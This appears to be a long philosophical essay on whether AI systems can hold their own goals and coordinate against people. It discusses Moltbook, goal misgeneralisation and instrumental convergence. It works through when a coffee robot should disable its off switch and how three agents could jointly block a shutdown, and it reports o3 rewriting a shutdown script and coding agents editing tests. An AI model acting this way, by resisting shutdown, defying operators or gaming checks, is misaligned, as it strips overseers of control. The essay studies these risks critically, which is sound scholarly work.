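Samuel chose by hand the features his program could consider, but modern developers often don't do this. In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton discuss AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers supplied the rules, a network, a reward for winning and a procedure for adjusting the network's numbers after each batch of games. They gave it no human games to learn from, and they reported that its play improved as they removed human input. Chai and Railton conclude that the old view that algorithms yield only what people build into them is increasingly out of date.

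An LLM's developers likewise choose its training text, example answers and rewards, but not the rules that result. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, adds that a system trained on a reward may not take that reward as its goal, so developers can choose the reward without choosing the goal. Samuel could correctly reply that the training procedure is itself an instruction, but that instruction is to keep changing the network until its results improve, and many different sets of internal rules would satisfy it.

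Chai and Railton accept that people still specify most of AI agents' final goals, and that the agents' freedom lies in choosing sub-goals and plans. Humans and other animals also revise their final goals. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* offers a reason to think that machines will not start doing so by themselves, based on a difference between beliefs and desires. Looking out of the window can correct someone's belief that it is raining, but no observation can show them that they ought to want rain. A new desire has to come from an existing desire or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection.

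The paper then calls a desire productive to the extent that it can direct behaviour in many situations. A rabbit's hunger is productive because, combined with a belief that there is salad nearby, it produces a desire to eat the salad. AlphaZero's desire is to get the pieces on a digital board into a winning position. This is much narrower than a desire to win chess matches, which would give the system a reason to persuade people to play. AlphaZero can derive only even narrower desires from it, such as a desire to advance a particular pawn, so getting better at chess will never lead it to want paperclips.

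That seems right about AlphaZero, but it is less reassuring about LLM agents. The argument makes an exception for outside influences, and training is one. Training can give a network broad desires, as natural selection gave them to rabbits, without anyone knowing exactly which ones. The paper considers the possibility that developers create a general agent while believing they have built a specialised one, but calls this unlikely because such a sophisticated machine would hardly come about by mistake. Today companies build general agents deliberately, so they would only have to be mistaken about what the agents want.

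### Whether learning makes a belief one's own

The philosopher Fred Dretske defended a criterion based on origin in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). He argued that an internal state counts as a belief that explains a system's behavior if it controls the system's movements because of what it indicates, and if it acquired that control through the system's own learning. The metal strip in a thermostat fails this test because it switches on the heating only as a result of an engineer knowing that it indicates cold and wiring it up. By contrast, when a bird eats a monarch butterfly, vomits, and avoids monarchs from then on, its own experience has given control of its behavior to a brain state that registers the wing pattern.

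Trained networks do much better on this criterion than programs that people write line by line, since training strengthens internal states because they carry useful information. Humans do fairly well too. Their learned beliefs meet it, but a newborn's startle at a loud noise does not, because that reaction got its function from the survival of the baby's ancestors rather than from anything the baby has learned.

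Donald Davidson's swampman story is a problem for any criterion based on what a system has learned. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact physical copy of Davidson, which walks to his house and carries on with his work. The copy has learned nothing, so Dretske's account implies that it has no beliefs, although it does everything Davidson would do. Companies routinely do something similar with AI systems when they train a network once and copy its weights onto thousands of machines. Whether each copy owns what the original learned is debatable, but the answer doesn't affect how any copy behaves.

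People can also use learning to give a machine beliefs they have chosen. Slocum and colleagues planted false beliefs in models by training them on documents. The models learned those beliefs, as they would learn beliefs of their own, but the researchers had chosen every one. Parents who control everything a child reads can do much the same. If the child's beliefs are still the child's own, then a machine's own beliefs can be exactly what its developers intended. So a machine that learned its beliefs isn't necessarily independent of the people who trained it.

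### Whether borrowed meaning counts

Searle argues that a computer's states have only derived intentionality, meaning that, like words on paper, they are about something only because people interpret them that way. If he is right, no amount of training can make a machine's goals its own.

Daniel Dennett answered with a story in "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987). Someone wants to see the twenty-fifth century and can get there only by lying frozen in a capsule for four hundred years. To protect the capsule, they build a robot around it that can move about, find energy and avoid danger. They cannot foresee what the robot will meet, so it has to make its own plans. It will also compete for supplies with robots that protect other sleepers. Searle must say that whatever the robot seems to want, it wants only in a derived sense, because it exists to serve the sleeper's wish.

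But biologists describe people in much the same way. Natural selection shaped human bodies and brains because they helped pass on genes, and human wants developed as part of that process. Dennett concluded that if being built for another purpose makes the robot's goals merely derived, human goals are derived too, so this test can't distinguish people from the robot.

Searle reasonably replied that natural selection has no purposes. Unlike an author, who can give a word meaning, a process with no mind has no meaning to give, so human thoughts can't have got theirs from it. He thought they had meaning of their own because of what brains do. This reply is harder to apply to trained networks, because nobody assigned meanings to their internal states, and researchers need probes to find out what those states track. A follower of Searle can still say that the states mean nothing until someone interprets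 them. The dispute then returns to what brains can do and computers can't, and no observation of a machine's behaviour will settle it.

For people who meet Dennett's robot, it matters very little whether its goals are its own or its programmer's. If it classes a rescue party as thieves, it will fight them off, and its hibernating owner can't tell it to stop. A machine can pursue a goal that came entirely from humans for centuries without any human controlling it.

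### Stability and role-play

A goal that disappears when someone rewords the request hardly seems to belong to the system. Ward notes that irrelevant features of a prompt can change what an LLM does, and he gives this as a reason to doubt that LLMs are agents. He would more readily call a system an agent if it pursued coherent goals robustly across a range of environments.

The best-known account of this instability is *Role play with large language models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds. The paper compares an LLM in conversation to an actor improvising a character. In a game of twenty questions, a person picks an object and sticks to it, but an LLM can say it has thought of one and answer questions without having settled on anything. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier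 answers equally well. The paper describes the model as maintaining many possible characters at once, a range that narrows as the conversation goes on.

On this view, an LLM that begs a user not to switch it off is playing a part it learned from human writing, including a great deal of science fiction. The wish to survive belongs to the character, and the network underneath has no wishes. The behaviour is still unsafe on this view, because a model that can send emails or move money can do harm while in character.

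Role-play best describes a model that has learned only to predict text and gets its character from the prompt. Developers then train most models further to keep to one character by default. In Slocum and colleagues' study, models held on to many planted facts when another LLM disputed those facts, which would be surprising if the models had only casually adopted a role. If an actor played the same part in every setting and could not stop, it would be hard to distinguish the part from the actor's personality.

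People are not perfectly stable either. Someone can be timid at work and domineering at home, and small changes in the wording of a survey question can shift the answers. But most adults have some commitments that stay the same whoever they are with, so they pass a test of stability to a degree. Stability alone doesn't show that a goal is a machine's own, though, because it may come from outside. A thermostat that someone has set to 20 degrees keeps that target all winter. An LLM agent will have the same goal every morning if its program loads a file stating that goal at the start of each session, but whoever wrote the file keeps the goal in place.

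### Endorsement and free will

Harry Frankfurt tied ownership of a desire to how the person regards it. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), he imagined two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates it and wants to be moved by his desire to stay clean, while the other is happy to be an addict. Frankfurt used the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to lead one to act. The happy addict has made the craving his own in a way that the unwilling addict has not. Frankfurt called a creature that has no second-order volitions a wanton, and he counted animals and very young children as wantons.

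Ward holds that a person must be able to examine and change their own aims, and in 2025 he knew of no research that had tested AI systems for this ability. In the closest work he cites, researchers trained LLMs to make risky decisions without ever describing the decisions as risky, and the models could afterwards report that they were inclined to take risks. But noticing a tendency is different from approving of it. Asking a model whether it approves of its values wouldn't help much, because an LLM can write a fluent defence of almost any value. Stronger evidence would be a system that could alter its own instructions and consistently preserved some goals while removing others. Ward thinks writers on AI risk have neglected the possibility that an AI could revise its own goals, because they often assume that goals are fixed.

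Outside influence can produce a person's endorsement of a goal as well as the goal itself. A man who grew up in a cult may sincerely approve of his own obedience, but that approval may itself be the cult's work. Requiring him to approve of his approval before it counts as his own leads to an infinite regress, since each new approval would need another. If endorsing a goal is enough to make it one's own, however the endorsement arose, then most adults pass the test, and so would a machine whose training had led it to endorse its goals. Failing the test would not make a machine safer, because it could still act on goals it didn't endorse, as an unwilling addict still takes the drug.

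In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), the philosopher Christian List counts a system as having free will if it acts towards goals on the basis of states like beliefs and desires, has alternatives to choose from, and controls its actions through those states. A state controls an action if the system would not have acted that way without it, and would have acted the same way with it in similar circumstances. This test avoids the regress because it doesn't depend on how the system came to have those states. List points out that courts already treat people this way. A judge asks whether the defendant was sleepwalking or acting under compulsion, not whether he controlled everything that formed his character. List adds that none of this requires consciousness.

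He limits the account to systems that are clearly easier to explain as making choices, a test much like Dennett's test for belief. He thinks a chess computer and the thermostat both fail it. He doesn't claim that any existing AI system qualifies. Against the objection that AI systems act only when someone prompts them, he compares them to hibernating animals, whose agency is dormant for part of the year. He also imagines a military drone that guards a coastline for long periods and responds to threats that nobody defined in advance.

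List's conditions help decide whether an action came from the machine's own internal states, but not whose purposes it served. A soldier who chooses to carry out an order acts freely, but the aim is his commander's. An AI agent might likewise have free will in List's sense even if people gave it all its goals.

### The case of Moltbook

In late January 2026 the developer Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents were supposed to post. Most of them ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that turns an LLM into a personal assistant with access to its user's apps and files. Within days agents appeared to be debating their own consciousness and founding a religion about crustaceans. Some posted manifestos declaring humanity obsolete, and one batch of 118 posts carried the same text, "Karma for Karma - AI Agents United - No more humans". Commentators took such posts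 as signs that machines had developed hostility of their own, but the AI governance researcher Ben Bariach (2026) notes in *Why AI Doesn’t Need A ‘Mind’ To Matter* that agents also posted manifestos in favour of humanity.

Humans may have written some of the posts on Moltbook, which had no way of checking whether a poster was an AI. Bariach describes how a Wired journalist posted there as an agent. The journalist's most successful post was about an agent's fear of death. Researchers at the security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each, according to *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026). Harlan Stewart of MIRI found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site.

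Where an agent did write the posts, its owner had usually given it a character. OpenClaw agents read a file called SOUL.md, which sets out their personality, and other files that cover their memory and routine. *When Agents Talk* (2026) overstates the owner's role when it concludes from these files that the human creator determines what the agent believes. The LLM also contributes what it learned in training, and *When Agents Talk* itself acknowledges that some owners leave their agents a good deal of latitude.

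Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to use the timing of posts to measure how much of the activity people had prompted. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to look at the site and decide whether to post, but a person can prompt a post at any time. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average length. Li took a result below 0.5, which meant regular timing, as a sign of autonomy, and a result above 1 as a sign of human involvement. Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent scored below 0.5 and 54.8 per cent scored above 1.

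The 118 identical posts came from accounts with very irregular timing. The earliest post against humanity that Li found was from 30 January, and its account scored 0.88, in the ambiguous range. On 31 January a security breach forced the site offline, and when it returned on 3 February every agent needed new login credentials. Posts against humanity then fell from 0.43 per cent of the total to 0.06 per cent, a steeper drop than for any other theme he tracked. Li concludes that humans probably staged the manifestos through AI agents.

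That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Li had no posts of known origin on which to test the timing method, so he could not check how often it errs. OpenClaw runs on the user's own device, so an agent's posts may be irregular only because its owner keeps closing the laptop. The outage is not conclusive either, because people had to reconnect every agent afterward, including any that had been acting alone. The fall may show only that the owners of the hostile agents had lost interest. Li's account of the outage is also inconsistent. He says it lasted 44 hours, but the times he gives are about 68 hours apart, and he reports in one place that human-influenced accounts came back first and in another that regularly scheduled ones did.

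Other researchers disagree about how independent the agents were. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) describes most of them as running autonomously on schedules, while *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) says that nobody can tell from the data whether a given agent is autonomous, directed by a person or simply a person. The safest conclusion is that no one has shown that any of the hostile posts were free of human prompting or that people were behind all of them. The clearest joint action on the site seems to have had a human source. Four accounts, which Li attributes to a single operator, wrote almost a third of the comments in his early data, often within seconds of one another.

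Even an unprompted manifesto would be weak evidence of an independent goal, because LLMs have learned from many stories about machines that rebel, and a forum full of AIs talking about their humans is an obvious cue to write another. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, a blog post from shortly after the forum's first weekend, suggests a better test. If the agents' religion forbade using tools on the Sabbath, the test would be whether they stopped using them in their ordinary work, even if that held up programmers' projects one day a week. Similarly, if an agent calls for the end of humanity at night and manages its owner's email faithfully the next morning, it has written about a goal but shown no sign that the goal guides what it does. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) studied claims about identity on the forum but left to later work the much simpler check of whether an account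 even keeps a consistent style from one post to the next.

*Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) measures how much each agent's output varied in meaning, using 13.5 million posts and comments that 181,585 agents made between January and June. On its scale, two unrelated posts by different Reddit users are about 0.89 apart. Posts by the same Reddit user within one week averaged 0.79 apart, and posts by the same agent averaged 0.49. The agents' figure also fell by about 0.013 a week over their first four weeks, while the Reddit users' did not fall. No owner is likely to have asked for this, so the agents did not get the tendency from their instructions. But it was a tendency to repeat themselves, and one owner complained that his agent had suffered "a complete loss of individuality".

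The agents that stayed varied tended to have owners who kept feeding them new material. One man widened his agent's subject from food prices to finance after noticing that it always responded to the same things. Lai and colleagues also surveyed 53 owners. Of these, 50 had changed their agent's setup, and about two-thirds of the 53 did so at least once a week. Owners in general may manage their agents less closely, because the survey covered only agents whose posts stood out from those of their peers, and fewer than a fifth of invited owners gave a usable response. At least for the agents surveyed, much of what looked like individual character depended on their owners' continued input.

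*What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) reprints a February post in which one account told the other agents something similar. The account pointed out that they posted at three in the morning and at weekends, when their humans had gone off to do human things. "You're not exercising agency," it wrote. "You're filling the gap." As with the manifestos, it is uncertain whether a person prompted the post.

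## How a machine's assigned goals can set it against people

According to the independent-goal version, machines could coordinate against people only if they had goals that nobody gave them. Searle and Samuel both traced a machine's aims to the people who program it, but a machine with no other aims could still come into conflict with those people. They may state a goal badly, or training may instil a different goal that happened to earn the same reward. Even a well-chosen goal can give the machine a use for things its operators don't want it to have.

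### Goals that people state badly

In one standard example, a household robot told to make dinner finds the fridge empty and cooks the family cat. The family wanted dinner, but they also cared about the cat and never thought to mention it. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) cites the example to show that people leave much of what they value unsaid.

Something similar has happened in practice, with lower stakes. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program trained to play a boat-racing video game by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when reward follows it. They wanted the boat to finish the race but rewarded the program for its score, which players earn by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there indefinitely, crashing into other boats and catching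 fire. It scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average but never finished the race.

LLMs have learned enough about people to recognize that they don't want their cat cooked for dinner. Mazeika and colleagues say that this kind of knowledge led many researchers to worry less about teaching machines human values. But the knowledge helps only if it guides what the system does. If developers reward a coding agent for passing tests, it may edit the tests so that they pass, even if it can explain that the developers want working code.

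### Goals that training gets wrong

A machine can learn the wrong goal even when it is rewarded for exactly the right thing. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. They rewarded the agent only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the right-hand end. In training, reaching that end had always meant reaching the coin, so the reward did not distinguish between the two goals. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system remains competent in new circumstances but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

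Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the mistake much rarer. But developers can use this fix only if they have already thought of the difference between the two goals.

The same researchers also trained an agent to open chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so picking up every one helped the agent open more chests. When keys became plentiful, the agent went on collecting more than it could use. It had learned to pursue keys for their own sake, though they were useful only for opening chests. These were small networks in simple games, where it was easy to see what the agent was pursuing, and it is much harder to tell what goal an LLM has learned.

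### Goals that make other things useful

A machine may also have exactly the goal its makers intended and still come into conflict with them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, because both help with almost any goal. Bostrom made a similar list in *Superintelligence*: survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Philosophers call these instrumental goals, because an agent pursues them only as a means to something else. The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that many different goals lead to the same few instrumental ones.

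The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates it with a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch coffee if someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. How strong the reason is depends on the circumstances. Suppose the robot will succeed with probability q if it stays on, and there is a chance p that someone will switch it off on the way. It could disable its switch first, but the delay would lower its chance of success by c. Disabling the switch is then the better plan when

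q − c > (1 − p)q, or more simply, pq > c.

If q is 0.9 and p is 0.1, the robot should disable the switch if doing so lowers its chance of fetching the coffee by less than nine percentage points. It doesn't need to fear death to do this, and it would let someone switch it off as soon as the coffee was on the table. Engineers can change the result by making the switch harder to disable, or by giving the robot a further goal of leaving the switch alone. Russell proposes leaving the robot uncertain about what people want, so that it treats someone reaching for the switch as evidence that it is doing something wrong.

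There is some evidence that real systems behave like this. Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes rewrote a script that would have shut down its computer partway through a set of maths problems. It did so much less often when it was told to allow the shutdown, which suggests that it was trying to finish the problems rather than to survive.

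### How different tasks can lead to a common goal

The same logic can give several systems a reason to work together. Suppose three agents run on one computer cluster. One checks a company's accounts, another translates its manuals, and the third searches for new drugs. The operators may shut the cluster down at midnight.

1. Each agent's task will take until morning, and none of them has any stake in the others' tasks.
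2. A shutdown would stop all three from finishing, so each has a reason to keep the cluster running, although nobody's instructions mentioned it.
3. If each agent has a 0.9 chance of success on a running cluster, and the chance of a shutdown is 0.3, preventing the shutdown is worth 0.27 to each.
4. If preventing it takes so much work that an agent acting alone would lower its own chance of success by 0.5, no agent will try alone.
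5. If they divide the work equally, each loses only about 0.17, so all three do better by cooperating.

This would be coordination against humans by aim, because the agents would be deliberately defying their operators, even though the operators had assigned all their final goals. The accounts agent still has no interest in drugs and only needs to expect the other two agents to do their share.

Agents that share an instrumental goal don't always have a reason to cooperate. All three agents benefit if the cluster keeps running, but the others can't use processor time that the translator is using, so a shortage of processors would make them rivals. The agents may also have better options than defying anyone. If they can save their unfinished work and resume the next day, a shutdown sets their work back very little, and they have little to gain by preventing it.

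### Whether a rational machine would seek power

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that Bostrom conflates the claim that things like resources and technology would be useful to a machine with the claim that it would be rational for the machine to pursue them. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he won't try to become one, because the effort and the risk of failure outweigh the benefit. Similarly, it would be irrational for a machine that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible to develop advanced technology first, because, in the terms of the coffee robot example, c is greater than pq.

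Gallow then asks what anyone could predict about a superintelligent agent if its desires were a random draw from all possible desires. He represents a set of desires as a function that gives each possible world a number, which is higher the better that world satisfies them. He makes three assumptions about the draw:

- The expected number is the same for every world.
- Numbers above and below that expected value are equally likely.
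- Learning the number for one world reveals nothing about the number for any other.

An agent with random desires that makes a single choice between two actions is therefore as likely to prefer the first as the second, whatever their consequences. For example, if it can only seize some resources or leave them alone, it is equally likely to prefer either option.

Biases appear when an agent has further choices ahead of it. Suppose the agent can either keep its present desires and later choose between outcomes a and b, or change its desires so that it will choose a. Keeping its desires gives it the better of two results, while changing them gives it only one. If the values of the three results are independent draws from the same distribution, keeping its desires will be the better option two times out of three. By similar reasoning, Gallow finds a bias towards actions that allow more choices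 later. He also finds a bias towards actions that leave less to chance.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence, and keeping more choices open can even conflict with survival. For example, an agent might be able to either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same two options again if it lives. Random desires will often favour the roulette, because many more courses of action begin that way. He concludes that the convergence thesis is "mostly false", and that people need to find out by experiment what desires AI systems will have.

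The mathematics is convincing, but assigned goals break the third assumption. To a robot that wants only to fetch coffee, all worlds without coffee are about equally bad, including nearly every world in which someone switches it off on the way. Learning how it values one of these worlds therefore tells us a lot about how it values the others. Gallow mentions that a machine trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want something random, but he sets the point aside. His result is a strong objection to the claim that any sufficiently intelligent machine would seek power, whatever it wanted, but a weaker one to the claim that agents with long tasks often have a reason to keep running. As he says, even agents with that reason will act on it only if they have no better option.

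Other philosophers have criticised the idea that a rational agent must protect its goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) argues that an agent can abandon a goal without failing to take the means to any goal it still has, so instrumental rationality does not forbid abandoning it. That may be right about what rationality requires, but to predict whether the coffee robot will accept new instructions, we need to know its goal while it is deciding, which is still to fetch coffee.

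### Whether selfishness needs natural selection

Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), objects on grounds from the philosophy of biology. He thinks people use the word "goal" for two different things. Evolved creatures have drives that persist in every context and serve a self they struggle to preserve, while digital systems have narrow targets that depend on context and involve no self. Genes have interests because their future spread depends on what happens to the creatures that carry them, but an LLM in use does not spread further by deceiving someone. Boudry therefore argues that an LLM only appears to deceive, just as it only appears to love when it says it does, and that it will do nothing unless someone prompts it.

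The engineer Eric Drexler attributes the difference to what selection acts on. In *The Resource Frame* he points out that an organism that fails to maintain itself passes nothing on, so every capacity animals have developed because it supported survival and reproduction. Machine learning developers select parameters, architectures and training procedures for how well they perform tasks, rather than selecting whole systems that have to survive. Boudry also quotes Drexler's observation that one AI "system" may consist of dozens of models, each started for a brief job, with no lasting entity whose survival could be at stake.

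The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks disagrees. According to *The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Simon Friederich, he argues that AI systems vary, descend from earlier versions and succeed or disappear in the market, so they already meet the conditions for natural selection, which tends to produce selfish and deceptive creatures. Boudry and Friederich reply that these conditions are a bare minimum. They argue that people guide the development of AI much as breeders guide the development of dogs, so even ruthless competition between companies need not favour selfish traits. They concede that AIs reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing agents that can replicate themselves.

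Boudry and Drexler give good reasons to doubt that today's systems want to survive in the way animals do, but a machine can have a reason to disable its off switch without that desire, as the coffee robot does. Training, which selects a system's parameters, can also produce troublesome behaviour when nothing threatens the system's survival. If developers reward an agent for finishing tasks, getting round obstacles will usually earn more reward than giving up, so training will reinforce it. Some of those obstacles may be restrictions that people put there on purpose.

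The remark about idle machines applies better to chatbots than to agents, which can work for hours after a single request or, like those on Moltbook, start on a schedule. Drexler's short-lived models can also serve one long-lasting goal if the program that starts them stores that goal in a file. Boudry accepts that a system that only mimics deceptive people can be worrying enough. His disagreement with the other side is therefore partly about whether such behaviour should be called "deception", and partly about whether machines have goals that persist from one context to another. Researchers have begun to measure this persistence.

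### What models choose when researchers ask

Mazeika and colleagues gave 23 LLMs pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they preferred. The outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers repeated the questions with the options in both orders. They then looked for a set of numbers that would explain the choices. Each outcome x received an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y was

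P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

Here Φ converts the gap between the two averages into a probability, which is one half if they are equal and approaches one as x's average rises further above the other. If a model chose haphazardly, no set of numbers would predict its choices well.

Utility scores fitted the models' preferences better as the models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, where a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. The largest models also named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time in open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. More capable models had more similar preferences, which could make systems from different companies more likely to favour the same outcomes.

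Some of these preferences were disturbing. OpenAI's GPT-4o ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American and treated one Japanese life as worth about ten American lives. Larger models were also more opposed to outcomes in which their own preferences would change, although Mazeika and colleagues say this does not show that the models resist such changes. More reassuringly, larger models tended to be more averse to gaining power by coercion.

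Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the answer format had created some of the results. When they asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale, which forced it to favour one country in each pair, it ranked some countries above others. On a five-point scale with a neutral option, it chose "No preference" for every pair. The forced choices may still reveal a leaning that the model has learned not to express, but a leaning that disappears when the model has a neutral option is weak evidence of a goal it would act on.

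In a larger test, reported in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) measured five models' preferences among 50 outcomes, either with no context or while the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall rankings were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, and models still preferred saved lives to debt. But 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other was 2.47 times as high in one context as in another. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

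Trhlik and colleagues' results on the stability of self-preservation preferences are mixed. They say these preferences were among the least stable, but three of the five models ranked the self-preservation outcomes in the same order relative to one another in every context. They also could not tell whether the context changed a model's preferences or only its guess about what the user wanted to hear.

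A model can also choose an outcome without working harder to bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, confirmed that seven models had coherent preferences. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, telling it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Other LLMs judged the entries without knowing which outcome was on offer. Entries written for an outcome the model ranked highly beat those written for one it ranked low 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better work, since entries written after they were simply told to try hard won 76.8 per cent of the time. Calling a model "world-class" at the task also helped, as its entries beat those it wrote when called "skilled" 61.2 per cent of the time.

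Harmful causes, by contrast, made the models' entries worse. When winning would fund something harmful, their entries won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with entries written for no cause, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals. The researchers had chosen causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. Values from training can therefore affect how well a model does an assigned job, even if its preferences between countries or policies do not.

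These findings partly support Boudry. LLMs have broad preferences that persist across contexts, but there is little evidence that they work towards those preferences whenever they get the chance. That makes agents less likely to turn on people to pursue a lasting goal of their own. It does less to prevent conflicts that arise from assigned tasks, because the prompt can keep a goal in place for as long as a task lasts.

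### Whether conflict requires a goal that nobody gave

A defender of the independent-goal version could say that the agents on the cluster acquired a goal nobody gave them, since no one told them to prevent a shutdown. But if instrumental goals count, the requirement is easy to meet, because any agent that can plan will form some. Goals from faulty training also count, since nobody asked the CoinRun agent to run to the right.

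If only final goals count, the cluster example shows how agents could defy their operators to complete tasks the operators had set. Because the case is imagined, it shows that the requirement has no basis in how goals work, not that real agents have coordinated in this way. The agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test that people had set them may be a real case. Under either reading, people cannot count on being safe just because they chose all of a machine's final goals.

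## Coordination between systems that have no beliefs

The three agents on the imaginary computer cluster cooperated because each expected the others to do their share. Such an expectation is a belief in the functional sense, so the example does not contradict the functional-belief version. But systems can also coordinate when nothing inside them deserves to be called a belief, provided that they face the same task many times and tend to repeat whatever has worked.

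### A code that nobody designed

The philosopher David Lewis described the standard example in 1969. A sender sees which of two states the world is in and sends one of two signals, A or B. A receiver sees the signal but not the state, and performs one of two acts. Act 1 is right in state 1, act 2 is right in state 2, and both players earn a reward when the act is right. Neither signal means anything at the start. A can come to stand for state 1 and B for state 2, or the other way round. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) calls these two perfect codes signalling systems.

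The philosopher Brian Skyrms looked for the simplest mechanism that would produce a code without prior discussion. Two players drawing balls from urns are enough. The sender has an urn for each state, containing one ball marked A and one marked B. The receiver has an urn for each signal, containing one ball marked 1 and one marked 2. The sender draws a ball at random from the urn for the current state and sends the signal marked on it. The receiver then draws a ball at random from the urn for that signal and performs the act marked on it. Both players put their balls back. After a success, each adds another ball of the kind it drew to the same urn. After a failure, the urns stay as they were.

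Suppose the two states are equally likely, state 1 comes up first, the sender draws A and the receiver draws 1. The sender's urn for state 1 now holds two A balls and one B ball, and the receiver's urn for signal A holds two balls marked 1 and one marked 2. The next time state 1 comes up, the chance of success is

2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 11/18,

compared with 1/2 before. The first product is the chance that the players repeat what they did, and the second is the chance that the sender draws B and the receiver happens to guess right.

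The same success makes state 2 slightly harder. If the sender draws A in state 2, the receiver now performs the right act only one time in three, so the chance of success in that state falls to 5/12. The average over the two states is 37/72, just over a half. But when the pair succeeds in state 2, there is a 3/5 chance that the sender drew B, in which case the success adds a ball linking B to state 2. One lucky round in state 1 therefore tips the players towards a code for both states.

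In 2009 Argiento, Pemantle, Skyrms and Volkov proved that with two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, this process leads to a perfect code with probability one. Early luck determines which of the two possible codes emerges. In *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (2011), Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès point out that the players need not know that they are coordinating, or even that they are in a game.

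The guarantee does not hold in larger games. Hu and colleagues proved that the expected success rate still rises on average, but that the players may settle on a flawed code. With three states and three signals, for example, they might use both A and B for state 1 and only C for states 2 and 3. They would always succeed in state 1 but confuse the other two, so they would succeed in only two-thirds of all rounds. Both theorems assume equally likely states. If state 1 came up 90 per cent of the time, a receiver that ignored the signals and always performed act 1 would already succeed in 90 per cent of rounds, which leaves little reward for learning a code.

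Stalnaker's account of belief may be loose enough to count the urns as having beliefs, since the balls in the receiver's urn for A come to track which state goes with A, change with evidence and guide what the receiver does. If so, almost any machine that learns can have beliefs, so it would not be reassuring if machines needed them to coordinate. On Dennett's stricter account, neither the urns nor the thermostat has beliefs, so the urns coordinate without them.

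### How pricing programs learn to charge more

Unlike the urns, pricing programs can harm people, because customers pay more when competing sellers all keep their prices high. In a 2015 sample of over 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, more than a third of the vendors already used software to set their prices.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated markets in which programs set all the prices. The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each one keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every situation s and every price a. The entry estimates the total profit that will follow from charging a in situation s, with later profits counting for less. After each period, the program updates the single entry for what it has just done:

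new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, a) + α · [π + δ · max Q(s′, a′)]

π is the profit the program has just earned, s′ is its new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry for that situation. The learning rate α sets how far the new result moves the old estimate, and δ sets how much the future counts. Suppose an entry is 5, the program earns 0.3, and the best entry for the new situation is 5.2. If α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95, the entry becomes 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 5.2), or about 5.04.

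In the main experiment, two firms sold similar products and each could charge any of 15 prices. The situation was the pair of prices from the previous period, so each table had 225 situations and 3,375 entries. The programs picked prices at random at first, then increasingly picked the price with the highest entry. They could not send messages, and nobody had told them to cooperate. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings, and generally ended a session once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

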